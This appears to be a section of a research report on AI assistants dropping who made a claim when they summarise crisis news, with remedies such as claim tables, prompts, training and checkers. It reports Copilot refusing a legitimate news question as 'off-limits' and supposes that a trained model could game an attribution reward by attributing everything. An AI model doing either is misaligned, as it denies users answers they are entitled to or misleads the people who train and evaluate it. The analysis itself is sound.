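The score may have caused part of this result. The researchers suspect that the instructions produced more sentences like "A reports X; B reports Y". The software can split such a sentence into two claims and count each as one-sided. "Employees said withdrawals had stopped; the bank denied it" could therefore score worse than a vague sentence, though it is the better summary. Keeping the source as part of each claim would fix this, because no document contradicts the claim that employees said it.

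ConflictScore also weights every document equally. If nine outlets copy the employees' story and one prints the bank's denial, the severity falls to 1/10, even though there are still only two accounts, one from each side.

Another kind of judge does check attribution. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) replaced the single question of whether a summary is faithful with 30 narrower ones, which a model scores from 1 to 10. Six concern certainty, including whether the summary drops words such as "may", turns a preliminary finding into a fact, or keeps the original's "attribution of claims to specific agents, studies, or evidence". Others check whether it credits a claim to the wrong person.

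A small program, trained on English examples that people had labelled, used the scores to judge whether each summary was faithful. On BBC news summaries in eight other languages, the method was right 74.9% of the time on average, with faithful and unfaithful summaries weighted equally, compared with 72.0% for the best competing method. These figures cover all kinds of errors, so they don't show how well the attribution question works. The program also averages the six certainty scores, so a summary that loses a source could still get a good average if the other five scores are high. An attribution test should use the attribution question's score on its own.

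Researchers can partly correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Suppose that a judge catches 80% of lost attributions and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If the true loss rate is 20%, the judge will report 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. Working backwards,

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20.

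If the true rate were 5%, the same judge would report 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate. The correction also works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. Kaliutau found that judges approved many more altered claims when the surrounding text had been reworded, so people should check a sample of each model's summaries.

### Data that researchers could reuse

Several public collections contain part of what the test needs. In TREC Temporal Summarization, a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran from 2013 to 2015, systems had to pick out new information as it appeared in a time-stamped stream of web pages about events such as storms, accidents and shootings. In CrisisFACTS, a similar competition that began in 2022, systems produce daily summaries of disasters from news and social media. Both are good models for replaying a crisis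 in order. But they reward systems for finding important facts, which they can do without saying who reported them.

The PHEME collection contains Twitter conversations about rumours during breaking news, including the 2014 Sydney siege and the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Journalists marked the rumours as true, false or unverified, so the data include early claims that turned out to be true. The events are so old and well known that any current model's training data probably include how they ended. The collection would therefore be more useful for training labellers or testing automatic judges than for measuring the latest assistants.

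*CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent claims, produced from 2025 Community Notes on X. It has 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages, of which 9,970 are true. Each has a date, a label and links to evidence. In the researchers' check, the labels matched independent judgments 90.3% of the time.

The collection doesn't include the original posts, so researchers would have to trace who first made each claim and collect news reports from the time. On these claims, Grok 4.3's macro-F1 score rose from 54% without web search to 84% with it. Some of that gain may have come from leakage, meaning that the search found pages published after the claim, including fact checks that a user at the time couldn't have read.

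### How many episodes are enough

A test with 40 episodes and 15 claims in each has 600 claims, but they don't provide as much information as 600 unrelated ones. Claims from the same episode share articles, sources and a topic, so an assistant that drops one source is more likely to drop the next. Statisticians express this similarity as a correlation, *ρ*. With *m* claims per episode, the effective number is

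total claims / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

If *ρ* is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8. The 600 claims then count as about 158. At a loss rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 158) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8 percentage points. Treating the claims as unrelated would give a margin of 4 points and make the test look twice as precise as it is.

| Design, with a correlation of 0.2 | Claims | Effective number | Margin at a rate of 50% |
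|---|---|---|---|
| 40 episodes, 15 claims each | 600 | 158 | 7.8 points |
| 40 episodes, 30 claims each | 1,200 | 176 | 7.4 points |
| 80 episodes, 15 claims each | 1,200 | 316 | 5.5 points |

Doubling the number of episodes helps much more than doubling the number of claims per episode, which hardly helps. With 40 episodes, even an unlimited number of claims would count as no more than 200 independent ones. Labelling each claim at three snapshots doesn't triple the sample either, because the three labels concern the same claim.

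Measures that use only some of the claims are less precise. If each episode has four established claims, the false-doubt rate is based on 160 claims, which are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the margin of error is almost 10 percentage points. The test could then distinguish an assistant that doubts 10% of established facts from one that doubts 40%, but not reliably from one that doubts 15%.

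Once the labels exist, the researchers can estimate the margin of error without guessing the correlation. They can draw 40 episodes at random from their 40, allowing repeats, recalculate the loss rate, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin. Zhang and Stadie used this method with groups of related forecasting questions. To compare two assistants, the researchers should give both the same snapshots and calculate the difference between their loss rates in each draw, so that an unusually difficult episode affects both.

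## What keeps attribution in place, and at what cost?

To protect a phrase like "the ministry said", AI companies can write rules for a model's behaviour, add instructions to each request, make the system list its claims before it writes, train the model differently, check the finished text, or change how the product displays news. Added instructions are the cheapest remedy, but in tests on science writing, about 40% of rewrites still changed how certain the original was. Listing the claims first makes a summary much easier to check but costs about eight times as much. Only one of the studies below used reports from real disasters, and none measured whether summaries named the person or body that made a claim.

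### Rules for the model

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the company behind Grok, all publish some of the rules they give their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), uses a "chain of command" to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels of authority, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists expressing uncertainty as only a guideline in the February 2025 version. If it is still a guideline, a company that builds a news app on an OpenAI model can ask for short, confident answers, and the model should comply.

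The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one and put a confident wrong answer last. That order suits trivia, but an hour after an explosion the model can't verify which answers are right. The ranking also has no place for "The ministry said 40 people died", which neither hedges the death toll nor states it confidently.

In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This could help if a user had asked "Why did Russia attack Poland?" an hour after the explosion in Przewodów. But the rule concerns users' assumptions, so it doesn't address summaries that drop the source of a claim reported in an article.

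Anthropic asks Claude, in the constitution it published in January 2026, to hold calibrated beliefs based on evidence, even when they conflict with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. The passage allows Claude to doubt a ministry's death toll but doesn't require it to tell readers that the number came from a ministry. Anthropic came closer to addressing attribution in its November 2025 standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, where it told the model not to be overconfident about whether search results are valid.

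In its published instructions from July 2025, xAI told Grok to answer questions about current events by looking for sources representing all parties and assuming that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. It also told Grok not to mention this assumption to users, so Grok was meant to weigh its sources privately. When a summary attributes its claims, readers can do some of that weighing themselves.

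None of these passages requires a model to name whoever made an unconfirmed claim, and a written rule wouldn't guarantee that it did. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Model Spec as a target, not an account of what its models already do. *SpecEval* (2025) asks whether researchers can measure how closely models follow such documents. Such an audit could check whether a model expresses uncertainty as instructed, but it can't check compliance with an attribution rule that nobody has written.

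### The broadcasters' standard

EBU's toolkit sets a more detailed standard. Several of its examples show that an assistant can mention a source and still leave out what readers need to know about it. Perplexity attributed a remark about President Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that he was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance. When the Swedish broadcaster SVT asked why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity merged two explanations from opposing sides of the war. Gemini used two Kremlin pages and one Russian embassy page to answer a question about how long Vladimir Putin had been president. EBU wants assistants to disclose such affiliations.

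The toolkit is stricter about attributing opinions than factual claims, so an assistant could arguably meet it by writing "at least 40 people may have been killed" with a link, without naming the source. A rule modelled on AP's would close this gap by requiring the assistant to name whoever made a disputable claim in the same sentence as the claim, unless independent evidence has settled it.

The toolkit has no legal force. EBU and its members are also pressing European and national regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity.

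### Adding instructions

A company can change a model's standing instructions in minutes, without retraining it. Belem and colleagues tested how much changing the instructions helps when models rewrite scientific findings. They added three instructions, one on top of another: keep the meaning intact, add nothing unsupported, and don't change how certain the text sounds. The table gives averages for five models.

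| Task | Certainty changed, original request | Certainty changed, all three instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting as news | 64.3% | 41.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 50.6% | 40.1% |

The instructions prevented about a third of the changes in news rewriting and a fifth of those in paraphrasing. The first two instructions prevented similar proportions of increases and decreases in certainty, so the models still strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. Only the third instruction removed most of that bias.

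Removing the bias can still leave errors in individual claims. Suppose a model rewrites 100 statements about a war and makes 20 of them firmer and 20 weaker. The average certainty may be right, but 40 statements express the wrong degree of certainty, and a reader who sees one of them isn't helped by an opposite error in another. Belem and colleagues conclude that the instructions mainly rebalance the errors. They suggest showing the model examples of good rewrites, or generating several rewrites and rejecting those that change the certainty.

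These results are only indirect evidence about attribution, since none of the three instructions mentions sources. An instruction such as "name whoever made each unconfirmed claim" might work better, because it asks for something the model can find in the text, while certainty is a matter of degree. In the ConflictScore tests, detailed instructions to hedge and attribute barely changed the scores, but the scoring method may have hidden an improvement.

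### Listing the claims before writing

A system can also record who said what before it writes any sentences. In an invented example, a fuel depot in a port catches fire during a border conflict. A news agency's photographer sees the flames. The agency reports that the regional governor blames a drone from across the border, and that the port authority says two workers are in hospital. Later a newspaper repeats the governor's statement, adds a denial from the neighbouring country's army, and reports that the port authority now says three workers are in hospital. The system turns the two articles into a table.

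| Row | Claim | Speaker | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The depot is on fire | The agency's photographer | 14:05 | Established |
| 2 | A drone from across the border hit it | Regional governor | 14:10 | Disputed (row 3) |
| 3 | The army there launched no drones | That army | 14:50 | Disputed (row 2) |
| 4 | Two workers are in hospital | Port authority | 14:15 | Replaced by row 5 |
| 5 | Three workers are in hospital | Port authority | 15:00 | Latest figure, one source |

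The model then writes from the table alone and marks each sentence with the rows it used:

"A fuel depot in the port is on fire (1). The regional governor said a drone from across the border had hit it, but the army there said it had launched none (2, 3). The port authority said at 15:00 that three workers were in hospital, up from two earlier (4, 5)."

The table gives the governor's statement one row, however many outlets repeat it. The system can't blend the figures of two and three into "two to three workers", because row 4 is marked as out of date. An ordinary program can also catch most lost sources. If a sentence uses a row that isn't established, the program rejects it unless it includes the speaker's name. That check would still accept "the port authority confirmed", so the verb needs a separate check.

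The status column is the hardest to fill in, because the system has to decide when evidence is independent. Mistakes in the table also carry over into the summary. If the model assigns the governor's claim to the army, it will write a fluent sentence with the wrong source.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tested a system in which a model splits each article into single claims and copies the exact words that support each one. Software then searches the article for those words and discards the claim if it finds no close match. The system groups claims from different articles with the same meaning. It checks that each claim implies the other, because software that measures similarity rates "30 killed" and "47 killed" as alike. Without this check, the share of matched pairs that were correct fell from 90% to 71%. The system then flags contradictions, selects the most important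 claims and writes sentences that end with claim numbers. A second model checks each sentence against the words it cites.

Guan compared this system with an ordinary language model that cites passages and with an earlier method that selects passages from the articles before writing.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Passages selected first | Guan's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between sources that the summary showed | 18% | 22% | 61% |
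| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Time a person needed to check a claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

The first row is the most relevant to a war. A conflict between articles counted as caught only if the summary gave both sides and credited each to an article that reported it. The ordinary model usually gave only one version, so its readers wouldn't have known that the articles disagreed. Guan's system still missed about four conflicts in ten, and when it attributed the two sides, it was right 73% of the time. Citing shorter passages, which the earlier method also did, accounted for most of the time saved in checking.

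The system guarantees that every sentence can be traced to particular words in an article, but Guan emphasizes that those words may not support the sentence. The system also has no separate field for the speaker, the time or the status of a claim. In the port example, it could record "Two workers are in hospital" with the number of the agency's article and leave out the port authority.

It could also make repetition look like confirmation. If ten outlets repeated the governor's statement, the system would merge their reports into one claim with ten supporting passages. It treats claims that appear in more articles as more important, so this one would be more likely to reach the summary, possibly with all ten citations. Recording the speaker would help, because the system could then count ten articles that quote the governor as one source.

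### Choosing sentences before rewriting them

A simpler method selects whole sentences from the documents, then asks a model only to make them read smoothly. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested it for intelligence analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. The 2023 experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and compared the method with direct summarization on news articles, cyberattack reports and CrisisFACTS, the collection of posts and news about disasters.

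For each summary sentence, software picked up to three sentences that might support it, and annotators judged whether they did. The two-step summaries were easier to trace in all three collections. But in the disaster collection, only 58.9% of their sentences had full support, compared with at least 74% in the other two. Many of the disaster texts were fragments of social media posts, some cut off in the middle. Some supporting sentences described an earlier or later moment, when the facts were different. Both problems are common in the first hours of a crisis.

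| Collection | Contradicted by a cited sentence, direct summary | Contradicted by a cited sentence, two-step summary |
|---|---|---|
| News | 13.3% | 5.6% |
| Cyberattacks, judged by general analysts | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| Disasters | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The two-step method reduced contradictions in the first two collections but not in the one closest to crisis news. Each percentage is based on only 30 summary sentences and three annotators. The news comparison also gave the two-step method an advantage, because the software searched an extract of about five sentences instead of ten whole articles, and could show the annotators three of those five.

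The rewrite in the second step can still damage a sentence that the first step copied perfectly. One report on a cyberattack described a network break-in as "likely", and the rewrite changed this to "highly likely". On the scale American intelligence analysts use for "likely" and "very likely", that could turn a probability of 60% into one above 80%. Publishing the selected sentences without a rewrite would avoid this, though they might read badly together. A sentence would also still lose its source if the original named that source in the previous paragraph.

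### Training for faithful wording

Training changes a model's default behavior, so it can work without a reminder in every request. For attribution, the closest training method so far is the one Liu and colleagues used to make small models state their confidence faithfully. They also rewarded correctness, so the models couldn't score well just by sounding unsure.

Part of the method rewards a model for knowing how well it has done. Let *F* be the share of sentences in an answer whose stated confidence is close to the model's internal confidence, and let *P* be the model's own prediction of that share. The accuracy of the prediction is

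*Z* = 1 − (*P* − *F*)².

If eight sentences out of ten match and the model predicted six, *Z* is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. If it predicted only one, *Z* is 0.51. When an answer is more faithful than the model's other attempts at the same question, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*, which is 1.96 in the first case and 1.51 in the second. The model therefore learns most from faithful answers that it judged correctly. This method improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

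A separate step turns the confidence scores into hedges, so a company could change the style of the hedges without retraining the model. On average, people preferred the resulting wording to that of the best competing method in 96% of comparisons.

This training targets a model's confidence in its own answer, not in a ministry's claim, so protecting attribution would require a different reward. A company could give the model articles with labelled claims and reward summaries that say who made each unconfirmed claim. It would also have to penalize summaries that name the wrong speaker or add needless doubt. Otherwise, the model could earn a perfect score by attributing everything, even undisputed facts such as the date.

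Training a model to keep attribution would first require people to label many articles. A second model would probably judge most of the summaries, and the trained model could learn its errors. If the second model rated "the ministry confirmed" as highly as "the ministry said", the training would not discourage "confirmed". But a company pays for the training only once, and it doesn't slow down answers.

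### Checking the finished summary

After writing a summary, a system can also compare each sentence with its source and repair or delete any the source doesn't support. In Guan's system, this check raised the share of citations that supported their sentences from 77% to 84%. When Guan ran the same check on the ordinary model's summaries, the share rose only from 59% to 64%, and the summaries lost a good deal of content. A checker can usually repair a sentence when it can trace the sentence to the exact words it came from, but otherwise it often has to delete it.

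Guan's checker tests only whether a claim is supported, so it could miss a dropped source. A check for attribution would have to determine whether the article makes the claim itself or attributes it to someone else.

Suppose a summary service reports 200 unconfirmed claims in a day and drops the source of 50. A checker that catches 80% of the lost sources and wrongly flags 10% of the good sentences would find 40 of the 50 errors and raise 15 false alarms. If the system repairs all 40, the loss rate falls from 25% to 5%. The false alarms matter less if the system rechecks the article than if it automatically adds "reportedly". The check needs at least one more model call, and a repair needs another.

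### Times, corrections and live pages

Other remedies change what readers see around the summary. A timestamp can tell them which moment the information describes, but only if it dates the claim rather than the summary. In one example collected by the EBU, Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne in June 2025 that two NASA astronauts were expected to return to Earth that February, although they were already back. A label showing when Copilot wrote the answer would have read "June 2025" and made the old information look current. Wording such as "The port authority said at 15:00" avoids this by dating the statement itself.

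Visible corrections are harder for an assistant than for a newspaper, which can put a note on the article. The assistant would have to keep a record of what it told each user. A claim table would make this easier, because the system could record that a user had seen row 4. When row 5 replaced it, the system could send an alert or point out the change the next time the user asked about the fire. The company would then have to store more about what people read, and some users would object.

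An assistant can also give only the established facts and send readers elsewhere for the rest: "A fuel depot in the port is on fire. This page has live updates on the cause and the injured." On a live page, editors can date each entry and correct it in public. But many readers won't click, so they won't learn that the governor blames a drone or that the army denies it.

The most drastic option is to switch summaries off, as Apple did for news notifications and Google does for some breaking stories. This prevents all summary errors, but the EBU also counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked about a rural doctor accused of abusing patients, one of the country's biggest stories, Copilot replied that the case was "off-limits". A company that switches summaries off also needs a way to recognize a crisis early, when few outlets have reported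 it. People who get no answer may turn to another chatbot or to social media, where claims may have no source.

### Length, delay and excess doubt

The port example gives an idea of how much space attribution takes.

| Version | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No sources | A drone from across the border has set fire to a fuel depot in the port. Three workers are in hospital. | 21 |
| Sources only | A fuel depot in the port is on fire. The regional governor blames a drone from across the border; the army there denies launching one. The port authority says three workers are in hospital. | 34 |
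| Sources, time and earlier figure | A fuel depot in the port is on fire. The regional governor said a drone from across the border had hit it, but the army there said it had launched none. The port authority said at 15:00 that three workers were in hospital, up from two earlier. | 47 |

The second version is about 60% longer than the first, partly because it includes the army's denial, which the first leaves out. Thirteen words hardly matter in a chatbot's answer but could be too many for a phone notification. If there is room for only nine words, "A fuel depot in the port is on fire" is better than the drone claim without its source.

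Repeating "said" in every sentence also makes a summary tedious. A writer can avoid this by grouping a speaker's claims under one attribution, as in "The port authority said three workers were in hospital, the fire was contained and the road was closed." But another system may later extract only "the road was closed" and lose the source.

Users may dislike even useful qualifications. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, following user feedback, would reduce unnecessary "dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". The update could help crisis summaries by making them less overly declarative, and losing unnecessary caveats needn't hurt them. But a model trained to drop caveats could treat "nobody has confirmed this" as unnecessary. OpenAI says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue, and a person deciding whether to drive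 past a burning depot may benefit from a caveat they find annoying.

Delay is a bigger obstacle for claim tables. Guan's system added 65 seconds to each summary, and in January 2026 OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of one of its models after observing that users preferred faster responses. By Guan's figures, each check is 22 seconds shorter, so readers make up the delay only if they check at least three claims.

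In a crisis, though, many people ask about the same event, so a company could extract the claims from the articles once for everybody. That extraction is most of the extra work. If the company added the claims from each new article to a shared table, each answer would need only the writing step and a check, and people would wait little longer than they do now. This wouldn't work as well for a local event that few people ask about, or for an unusual question that needs articles the system hasn't processed.

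Excess doubt is the easiest drawback to overlook because each cautious sentence looks harmless. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve certainty, some of the results reversed slightly, with more claims weakened than strengthened. A strict attribution rule could likewise make settled facts sound disputed. The status column has to change as evidence arrives, or the system will keep writing that the governor blames a drone after investigators have found its wreckage.
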